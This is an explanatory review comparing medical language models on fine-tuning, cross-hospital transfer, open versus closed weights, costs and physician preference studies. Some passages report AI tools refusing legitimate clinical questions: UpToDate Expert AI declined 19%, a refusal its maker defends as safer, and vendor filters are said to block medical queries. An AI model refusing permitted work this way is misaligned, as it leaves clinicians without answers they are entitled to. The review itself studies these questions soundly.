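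Prompted GPT-4 was far ahead on MedQA, but fine-tuned Llama 2 did better on PubMedQA. On PubMedQA, a model can improve a lot by learning how the annotators used "yes", "no" and "maybe". MedQA questions can cover almost anything in medicine, and training on them can't replace the knowledge that a much larger model gained in pretraining.

In the first three tasks, the text contains the information, and the difficulty is applying the annotators' rules. To get credit for a disease name, a model must mark exactly the words the annotators marked. A fine-tuned BioBERT matched 863 of 960 names, while no prompted model matched more than 512.

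Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the medical model PMC-LLaMA, which did worse than Llama 2 on 10 of the 12 sets. PMC-LLaMA's older base model may explain some of the difference.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer work still finds a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning on tasks like these. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tests open-weight models on finding and classifying terms in Japanese clinical text. With zero-shot prompts, the best F1 was 0.337, well below the scores of two fine-tuned BERT models. After fine-tuning, all eight models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. The fine-tuned models could also write longer outputs, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole improvement.

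The emergency-department study shows the same difference between narrow and broad tasks with a recent closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares that model's zero-shot score with the best score among the eight fine-tuned models.

| Task | Best fine-tuned small model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 66.0 | 62.7 |
| Urgency level, also accepting one level too urgent | 80.6 | 82.5 |
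| Which specialists to involve | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Likely diagnoses | 68.8 | 74.4 |

The small models did best on tasks with few possible answers and worst on diagnosis, which has very many. Their lead on the exact urgency level is about 14 of roughly 417 test patients, which could easily be chance. Their lead on specialists also calls for caution, because the tuned models had learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's own choices. The dataset did not record referrals, so Zhang and colleagues had Claude generate the reference answers from the final diagnoses.

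### Does it help with unfamiliar questions?

Fine-tuning on one set of exam questions can improve a model's results on others. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned four models on several multiple-choice sets at once. Llama-2-7B's average score across all their multiple-choice sets rose from 42.9% to 53.5%, higher than that of the untuned Llama-2-13B. MPT-7B, which had been no better than guessing, rose from 27.6% to 53.2%. Flan-T5-3B gained only 1.1 points, reaching 52.9%. It had already been trained on many language tasks and to follow instructions, so it had less to learn about the format.

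The researchers kept ten multiple-choice sets out of the training, and Llama 2 improved on these too. But some of the questions closely resembled training questions. The researchers examined the improved answers by hand and found that these similarities explained about 60% of the gain. The rest of the gain suggests that the model had learned something more general, though possibly only how to handle multiple-choice questions.

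Training Llama 2 on written answers did not improve its results on the unseen multiple-choice sets. On the unseen sets of written questions, whether the training helped depended on the overlap measure. There was therefore little sign that learning to write one kind of answer added medical knowledge.

### From one hospital to another

In most of these studies, the training and test cases came from the same hospital, and results can be much worse elsewhere. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four BERT-type medical models on questions about American notes and tested them at a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models' ROUGE-L and BLEU scores fell by at least 35%. Fine-tuning on local notes raised the scores by 27% to 53%.

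Part of such a loss can come from writing style. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. On one hospital's recordings, a version trained at another site scored 0.359 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.557 for a version trained at the hospital itself. Its BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning, was only 7.8% lower. The version trained elsewhere kept much of the content but did not match the hospital's writing style.

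When a model only has to assign a label, the style of its output can't explain a drop in its score. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) tests whether models can recognise emotionally loaded wording in clinical notes. A model trained on obstetrics and gynaecology notes lost 44% of its F1 score on notes from the MIMIC hospital. A model trained on the MIMIC notes lost only 11% on the obstetrics and gynaecology notes, perhaps because the MIMIC notes cover a wider range of patients.

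The benefit of fine-tuning can carry over to other institutions when a task has the same rules everywhere. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tunes eight models to assign codes from Germany's official catalogue of diseases. All eight also improved on tumour diagnoses from another institution. This outside test was small, but the result makes sense because both institutions use the same catalogue.

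### How many examples are enough?

The number of labelled examples needed for fine-tuning varies by task. Hasheminasab and colleagues got their local gains from 200 labelled notes, keeping a fifth of them for testing. The triage models improved with about 1,250 cases. With very few examples, prompting may be the only practical choice, as it was for most of the work in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on questions about patient records. Prompting with examples can also make fine-tuning less useful, which may be why Ateia and Kruschwitz saw no measurable gain from fine-tuning Mixtral for BioASQ.

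Predicting hospital outcomes can require many more examples, because the notes don't contain the answer. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Lang1 from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of notes from their own New York hospital system. They then fine-tuned it to predict five outcomes, including readmission within 30 days and insurance denial, with up to 362,259 labelled notes for readmission. The test notes came from a later period than the training notes.

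| Model | Weights | Adapted by | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Zero-shot prompt | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Zero-shot prompt | 0.595 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1 did little better than guessing on these tasks, regardless of how much text it was pretrained on. But pretraining on clinical notes reduced the number of labelled examples it needed. When fine-tuned on 100 examples, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama 3.2 model further pretrained on published biomedical text. As with MeLLaMA on hospital abbreviations, pretraining on notes helped more than pretraining on journal articles when the task involved notes.

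Lang1 also did well outside New York. In predicting readmission at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, the version fine-tuned on New York patients scored only 1.2 points below the version fine-tuned on Boston patients. Readmission means much the same thing in both places, and the New York hospital system had far more labelled cases.

### What fine-tuning costs

The computing for fine-tuning can be cheap. Fine-tuning on the local Pakistani questions took about three hours on one rented chip. Willems and colleagues needed between 68 and 210 hours for each pass through the intensive-care questions, and made at most two passes. At $2 per chip-hour, the longest possible run would cost about $840, compared with about $180,000 for pretraining Lang1.

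Labels are often the larger expense. The Pakistani study needed six clinical experts to label its 200 notes. Labelling costs less when the record already contains the answer, as with urgency levels and readmissions, or when experts can label a stock sentence once and reuse the label, as in *EchoQA*. Prompting still requires some labels, because a hospital has to check the answers. *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* describes a prompt that contained only six labelled reports, but the researchers used another 436 to develop it and 828 to test it.

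Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other work. According to *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), models fine-tuned on a medical task often lose much of their ability to follow instructions. Blending a clinical model's weights with those of a general chat model recovered much of that ability. Blending had also helped BioMistral. Models can lose safety behaviour too, even when the training examples are harmless, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025). Adding a very small number of well-chosen safety examples reduced harmful outputs by up to 41%.

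Low-rank adapters limit this damage because a hospital can add the adapter's update, BA, to the original weights W₀ for one task and remove it for everything else, which restores the original model exactly. Any damage remains while the adapter is in use, so users shouldn't treat a model tuned for triage as a general assistant.

The adapter also ties the hospital to one base model. Training fits BA to the particular weights in W₀. A newer model has different weights, and often matrices of a different size, so the old adapter will not work with it. To switch models, the hospital has to fine-tune again and repeat its tests, but it can reuse the labelled examples if its patients and recording rules have not changed. The maker of a closed model also decides how long a fine-tuned version remains available.

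## How far behind closed models are open ones?

A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines can only use open-weight models, so it needs to know how much accuracy it gives up. Open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones on licensing-exam questions. The best closed models mostly still lead on realistic cases and conversations, but several open-weight models beat some well-known closed ones there.

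### Recent cases from medical websites

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from four medical websites, two in English and two in Chinese. Each case had a reply from at least one verified physician. Language models turned each discussion into a description of the patient, a question and the physician's advice, and discarded cases where the advice contradicted published evidence. The researchers add cases every week so that some will always be newer than a model's training data.

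Each case has its own rubric, which a small language model wrote from the physician's advice. It contains six criteria on average, each worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | General | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | General | 28.3% |
| Baichuan-M3 | Open | Medical | 25.6% |
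| gpt-oss-120b | Open | General | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | General | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | General | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | General | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Open | General | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | General | 6.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | Medical | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | General | 5.1% |

GPT-5.2 scored almost 14 points higher than the best open-weight model, but the spread among closed models was much larger. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the checkable benchmarks in *Medmarks*, scored below three open-weight models here.

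Baichuan-M3, a medical model, scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro and every open-weight general model, making it a clear exception to Yan and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently outperform medical ones. They also take MedGemma's near-tie with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a sign that medical tuning makes a model efficient for its size. This is hard to accept because Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash and both models scored poorly. Qwen3-14B, which has about half as many weights as MedGemma and no medical training, scored more than twice as high.

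Despite the paper's title, the scores in the table are not free of contamination, because they cover all cases posted since January 2023, including many from before the models' training data ended. When the researchers counted only later cases, 32 of the 38 models scored lower, by at most 4 points. Some models may have memorised the older discussions, but the newer cases may also be harder or depend on newer knowledge.

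Missing knowledge seems to matter for smaller models. On cases from January 2026, giving models relevant medical texts through retrieval raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, but raised GPT-5.2's by only 0.3 points.

The rubric gives credit only for what one physician recommended, not for other sound advice, so GPT-5.2's score of 39.2% doesn't mean that most of its advice was wrong. GPT-4.1's grades also agreed only moderately with those of two physicians who checked 50 cases. The correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a model judge without a rubric. GPT-4.1 might favour other OpenAI models, although it gave GPT-4o one of the lower scores.

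### Openness, size and medical training

Open-weight models often score lower because they are smaller or because their makers spent less on training, not because their weights are public. Some also have medical training, so score differences in a table like the one above could come from size, training spending, medical training or a combination of these.

OpenAI has published HealthBench scores for both its open-weight and closed models, which helps separate the effect of openness from that of size. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, between the closed models o3 (59.8%) and o4-mini (50.1%). The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also open-weight, scored 42.5%. The two open-weight models were therefore about 15 points apart, while the larger one was about 2 points behind o3, the best closed model in the comparison.

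NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) provides a cleaner test of medical training. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, started with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. It trained separate versions for exam questions, diagnosis and medical conversations, then trained a single model to imitate them. The table compares that single model with its base and with larger general models, all with reasoning switched on.

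| Model | Type | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA | JAMA cases | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 42.3 | 69.2 | 62.3 | 88.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 87.7 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 23.1 | 49.3 | 71.3 | 87.8 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (1 trillion weights) | Open | 34.3 | 50.3 | 48.1 | 83.0 | 94.8 |
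| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | Open | 23.2 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 29.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 79.7 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 | 78.0 | 94.4 |
| KMed-31B | Medical, from Gemma 4 31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 94.4 |

The size of the gap depends on the test. On MedQA, the closed models lead the open-weight general ones by about one or two points. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 96.9% on the same questions, which leaves little room for any model to pull ahead. On published cases from JAMA, the closed models lead by at least 4 points. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant, Claude Opus 5 leads the best open-weight general model by 16 points,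 but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, another closed model, scores below two of the open-weight general models.

Size explains only part of the difference in scores. GLM-5.2 has 24 times as many weights as Gemma 4 31B. It scored 5 points higher on the JAMA cases but 7 points lower on the difficult specialist questions of MedXpertQA.

Medical training raised Gemma's scores by 28 and 17 points on the two conversation tests and barely changed its scores on the other three. KMed-31B and Gemma 4 31B have the same starting weights, so the extra training must have caused the difference. KMed-31B may not be a much better adviser, though, because its training, like Baichuan-M2's, closely resembled HealthBench's scoring, and the scores are not adjusted for length. It remains about 10 points behind the closed models on the JAMA cases.

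On questions about patients' records, *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* found that closed models were more robust to changes in the prompt, but that MedGemma 27B was highly competitive with a suitable prompt. A hospital that chooses an open-weight model may therefore have to spend more time on prompts.

### Tests built from treatment guidelines

The World Health Organization publishes an 80-page handbook that helps health workers treat sick children where doctors are scarce. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) turned its flowcharts into a network linking illnesses to symptoms, treatments, severity levels and follow-up times. A physician with long experience of the handbook built the network by hand because software could not reliably read the flowcharts. A program then generated 432 multiple-choice questions from the links, varying the wording, the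 child's age and the wrong options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for three of the five kinds of question.

| Model | All questions | Illness from symptom | Treatment | Follow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72 | 81 | 69 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 72 | 80 | 68 | 52 |
| o4-mini (closed) | 71 | 81 | 64 | 59 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 61 | 71 | 50 | 45 |
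| MedGemma-4B (open, medical) | 51 | 64 | 45 | 41 |

The three closed models effectively tied, and the two open-weight models were well behind. But both open-weight models are small, and the study didn't test a large one or Gemma 3 4B, the model from which Google built MedGemma-4B. The results therefore show that small models did worse on this guideline, but not whether openness or medical training made any difference.

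Flaws in the questions may also explain some errors. One question asks what a 21-month-old child with convulsions is most likely to have, and three of the four options are severe illnesses that could plausibly cause convulsions. With one wording of the follow-up question, accuracy ranged from 14% to 57%. The physician who built the network also checked the questions, so there was no independent review.

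Large open-weight models did much better on cancer guidelines. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,586 decisions from US guidelines and 419 treatment choices from published colorectal cancer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guidelines, at 37.2%. The open-weight models GLM-5.1, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.7 scored between 31.5% and 32.5%. The closed GPT-5.5 scored 30.2%, but the gap between it and those three could be due to chance. GLM-5.1 scored highest on the colorectal cases, at 33.8%, compared with 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores on these cases were low partly because the answer key records what the treating doctors did, often in unusual cases.

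The most serious errors were committing to a treatment too early or when the model should have asked for information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this on about 21% of the guideline questions, while the other seven models did so on 4% to 8%. Those seven include both closed and open-weight models, so caution doesn't seem to depend on openness either.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) is stricter, because a model passes a case only if it makes the right diagnosis, takes all the necessary clinical actions and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, passed 28.8% of cases. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed 23.4%, ahead of the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash (18.9%), but DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, passed 8.1%.

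### The newest models

As of early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have no published clinical results, and none of the case and conversation tests above includes a Gemini 4 model. The gaps between these models could be larger or smaller than the ones described here.

General rankings are a poor substitute for tests of clinical question answering. The top three entries in Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* are all closed Claude models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, but health questions account for only 35% of the index. The rest comes from broader tests of office work, tool use, long documents and reasoning, which Artificial Analysis chose because they resemble health care tasks.

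### Why a hospital might still choose open weights

The main reason to use an open model is privacy. According to NAVER, health services are often not allowed to send patient data outside the institution. *Beyond Kimi K3* (Athni, 2026) points out that a hospital can run an open-weight model inside its own secure systems and connect it to treatment protocols or records of tumour board meetings. A hospital can sometimes use a closed model, since some cloud services meet the legal requirements, but it then has to rely on a contract with an outside company.

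An open-weight model keeps patient records inside the hospital only if the hospital runs the model itself. Freyer et al. and Zhang et al. both accessed all their models, including the open-weight ones, through the online service OpenRouter. That was fine for exam questions and published cases, but real patient records would have been sent outside the hospital.

Open weights also let a hospital keep using the version it has tested. The maker of a closed model can change or withdraw it, and a newer version may be worse at a particular task. On the cancer guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.0% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 15.8%. Requests for more evidence fell from 155 with the older model to 4 with the newer one. A maker may also tighten its filters, which can block legitimate medical questions. Lundin and colleagues suggest keeping a test ready so that a hospital can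 choose a replacement quickly if that happens.

A frozen model does not learn about new drugs or guidelines, so the hospital would have to supply that knowledge through retrieval.

Staff or outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model's internal calculations, check the probability it gives to each possible answer, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same weights. Closed services rarely allow this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models generally reveal too little for reliable comparisons, and that researchers should not choose one over an open-weight model on reported performance alone. Even with open weights, nobody can rule out contamination without the training data. A hospital can also fine-tune an open-weight model on its own cases, where the gains can be larger than the gap between open and closed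 models.

### Hardware, speed and safeguards

The strongest open-weight models are too large for most hospitals to run easily. Athni imagines a small academic medical centre running a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, these take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip usually has 80 gigabytes, so the centre would need at least 18 of them, not counting memory for patients' notes. KMed-31B needs 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one. For a small hospital, the relevant comparison is therefore between a closed model and an open-weight one with perhaps 30 billion weights, where the gap is often wider.

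Long reasoning can also make answers slow. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives top speeds of 66 tokens a second for closed Claude and 216 for open-weight DeepSeek. At those speeds, a 500-token answer from Claude would take about 8 seconds. If DeepSeek wrote 2,700 tokens, including its reasoning, it would take 12 or 13 seconds, even though it writes three times as fast. A hospital's own machines may run the model more slowly. Switching reasoning off saves time but can lower accuracy. NAVER's version of KMed-31B without reasoning scored 50.2% on HealthBench Professional, 9 points lower than the version with it.

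The hospital also needs people to install the model, keep it secure and repair it when it fails, even at night. The hospital must provide safeguards that a closed model's maker would otherwise provide, such as filtering dangerous requests and watching for misuse. Staff must also recheck the model's safety behaviour after any fine-tuning.

### What does a question cost?

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Zhang and colleagues list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $0.95 and $3.15 for GLM-5.1. Suppose Claude writes 500 tokens per answer, which is close to the *Medmarks* average for leading closed models. Suppose GLM-5.1 writes either the same number or 2,700, which is close to the average for the older GLM 4.7. An exam question might take 200 input tokens, and a question with four hospital notes about 6,000.

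| Cost of 1,000 questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 500 tokens | GLM-5.1, 500 tokens | GLM-5.1, 2,700 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | $8.10 | $1.77 | $8.70 |
| Questions with four notes | $25.50 | $7.28 | $14.21 |

Claude costs $0.0255 per question with notes, of which $0.018 pays for 6,000 input tokens at $3 per million and $0.0075 for 500 output tokens at $15 per million. GLM-5.1 is much cheaper if both models produce the same amount of output. With longer reasoning, it loses its price advantage on exam questions but keeps part of it on questions with notes, where input makes up more of the cost.

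Zhang and colleagues paid $20.68 to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their cancer test and $3.73 to run GLM-5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro is cheaper per token than GLM-5.1 for both input and output, but its run cost $10.29, so it must have used far more tokens.

Those prices are for models that run on someone else's computers. A hospital with its own chips pays for them even when they are idle. At $2 per chip-hour, the price *Medmarks* uses, running one chip all day costs $48, as much as sending Claude about 1,900 questions with notes. Eighteen chips for Kimi K3 would cost $864 a day, as much as about 34,000 such questions. In *Comparing Open-source and Proprietary LLMs in Medical AI*, Hayat, Maslenkova and colleagues (2024) spent about $0.65 to run all of MedQA through GPT-4o. The 32 H100 chips they used for the open-weight models would cost $64 an hour at the same $2 rate.

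A hospital that asks a few hundred questions a day would therefore probably pay more to run its own model, even before paying staff. Cost is a good reason to run one only when the hospital asks thousands of questions a day and a model small enough for one or two chips can answer them well.

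## Which answers do clinicians prefer?

Word overlap, rubrics and model judges are substitutes for the opinion of someone who might use the answer. Researchers can also have clinicians score answers or choose between them. Such studies haven't yet settled whether specialised medical systems beat general models, because two large ones from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

### A small medical model against GPT-4o

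*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with two medical models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which trained both medical models. Most of their results are for the smaller model, which a hospital could run on its own machines.

Physicians wrote 500 cases, which were new and so could not have been in any model's training data. About 125 cases covered each of four tasks: summarising clinical text, answering questions about a patient's notes, answering questions about research text, and answering medical questions with no text supplied. Reviewers compared pairs of answers, shown in random order without the models' names. They judged factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness, and could choose either answer, call the two equal or reject both.

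| Task | Quality judged | Preferred the 8-billion-weight medical model | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Factual accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Summaries | Clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Summaries | Conciseness | 42% | 25% |
| Questions about notes | Factual accuracy | 35% | 24% |

On questions with no text supplied, the medical model led by only 5 points on factual accuracy and did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance. According to the paper's abstract, doctors preferred the medical model 45% to 92% more often. These are relative differences, so the lead sounds larger than it does in the table, where the 92% figure corresponds to 48% against 25%.

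The paper gives no confidence intervals for these preferences. If each of the 125 or so cases counts once, the 22-point lead in summary accuracy has a 95% interval of about 8 to 36 points. The 11-point lead on questions about notes has an interval of about −2 to 24, so it could be due to chance.

The panel also had only three physicians, and it's not clear that they were independent, because the paper calls them employees of the company in one place and outside contractors in another. Blinding should have limited any bias toward the company, but it couldn't remove the advantage on conciseness, which Kocaman and colleagues think may come from training their models to be brief. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of medical training, because it doesn't compare either medical model with its base model.

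### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Researchers can ask reviewers to score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 4, or to choose between two answers. Scores depend partly on how strict the reviewer is. One physician might give two answers a 4 and a 3, while a stricter colleague gives them a 3 and a 2, even though both prefer the first. Asking them to choose between the answers removes this difference, but it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is any good, which is why the reviewers in *CLEVER* could reject both.

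Blinding means hiding from reviewers which system wrote each answer. It is rarely perfect, because a physician who uses a product every day may recognise its layout or the sources it cites. Researchers can put all the answers in the same format, but then reviewers no longer see the answers as a user would.

Specialty matching gives each reviewer questions from their own field. A cardiologist is more likely than a neurologist to notice that an answer about heart failure relies on an outdated guideline. Kocaman and colleagues had every physician review every task regardless of specialty. They suspect that some of the many "equal" verdicts came from reviewers who didn't know the field well enough to choose.

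### How far do reviewers agree?

A simple percentage can exaggerate how well reviewers agree. Suppose two physicians mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and each accepts 90% of them. Even if they marked at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two physicians agree on 88% of the answers, κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A variant called PABAK fixes chance agreement between two categories at 50%, which would give a higher value of 0.76 for the same reviews.

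The physicians in *CLEVER* agreed poorly with one another. Kocaman and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. When the physicians compared the factual accuracy of the smaller medical model and GPT-4o, the correlation between single physicians ranged from −0.10 to 0.14 depending on the version of the measure, and every 95% interval included zero. But when they saw the same answers again two weeks later, they repeated about 83% of their own judgments. Each physician therefore had fairly stable opinions that the others often didn't share. With a panel of three, replacing one physician might have changed the result.

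Low agreement between reviewers matters less in a larger study if they disagree mostly at random, because their differences largely cancel out over hundreds of reviews. A preference that most reviewers share, such as one for longer answers, doesn't cancel out.

### General models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

The 2026 dispute is about products that many physicians already use. OpenEvidence answers medical questions with citations. It is free for verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising. UpToDate Expert AI is part of UpToDate, a medical reference service that Wolters Kluwer sells by subscription.

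*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested older general models on MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of rubric-graded health conversations. No clinicians reviewed the answers.

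A journal reviewer objected that an OpenAI model was grading another OpenAI model on an OpenAI test. The researchers replaced that judge with a majority vote among the three general models in the study. They also added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its privacy-compliant version of GPT.

Twelve US clinicians reviewed the answers to these questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of the 12, chosen at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged harmful or invented content. The researchers included the AI summaries that appear in Google Search, bringing the total to six systems and 1,800 reviews. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

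| System | Type | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 prompts) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

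The general models scored higher on all three tests, but Claude led OpenEvidence by only three questions on MedQA. The timing of the MedQA and HealthBench tests also favoured the general models, which answered in February 2026, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate had answered between September and November 2025. The researchers switched to newer general models for the final paper but kept the clinical tools' older answers. For the real questions, they collected new answers from both tools in February.

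On those real questions, all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less on individual answers. Scores for the same answer were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two reviewers, was only 0.10 to 0.20. When the researchers grouped the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), reviewers agreed about 78% to 92% of the time (PABAK 0.55 to 0.83). The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single answer.

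### Was OpenEvidence only harder to read?

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues take this to mean that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The reviewers' written comments only partly support this. Reviewers could add a comment to a low score, and the researchers sorted 101 of these comments by the kind of problem described. A comment could describe several problems.

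| System | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

OpenEvidence had about as many factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude and was by far the most disorganised. It also had more safety-critical omissions than the three general models combined. These counts are rough because they come from optional notes. In the formal reviews, the six systems did not differ significantly in how often reviewers flagged harmful or invented content.

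UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models, so its low average doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were worse. If reviewers gave every refusal a 1 on every criterion, the answers UpToDate did give would have averaged (3.17 − 0.19 × 1)/0.81 ≈ 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall score. Reviewers may have scored refusals higher than that, especially on safety, so 3.68 is an upper limit.

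According to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer defends the refusals, saying that it may be safer to decline a vague or risky question. His argument is reasonable for some questions, but whether it applies to the 19% depends on what clinicians had asked.

### OpenEvidence comes out ahead

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The study used 620 questions that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. A language model had lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. The questions covered 30 specialties. For example, one physician asked how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar control in a patient with prediabetes.

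The reviewers were 149 practising physicians in 36 US states, who each received questions from their own specialty. For each question, a program randomly picked two of four systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and showed their answers in the same format, without naming the systems. The physician then judged, on each of five qualities, whether one answer was much better or somewhat better, or the two were about equal. This produced 1,156 comparisons.

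The main measure is the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost:

> win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The remaining 40.3% were ties, so the win difference for that pair is 30.3 points. The table averages each system's results against its three rivals, weighted equally. It covers the main analysis, in which physicians saw the answers without citations.

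| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The 95% interval for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy is 18.4 to 30.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Most of the preferences were mild, though, and the lead shrinks to 9.6 points if only "much better" counts as a win.

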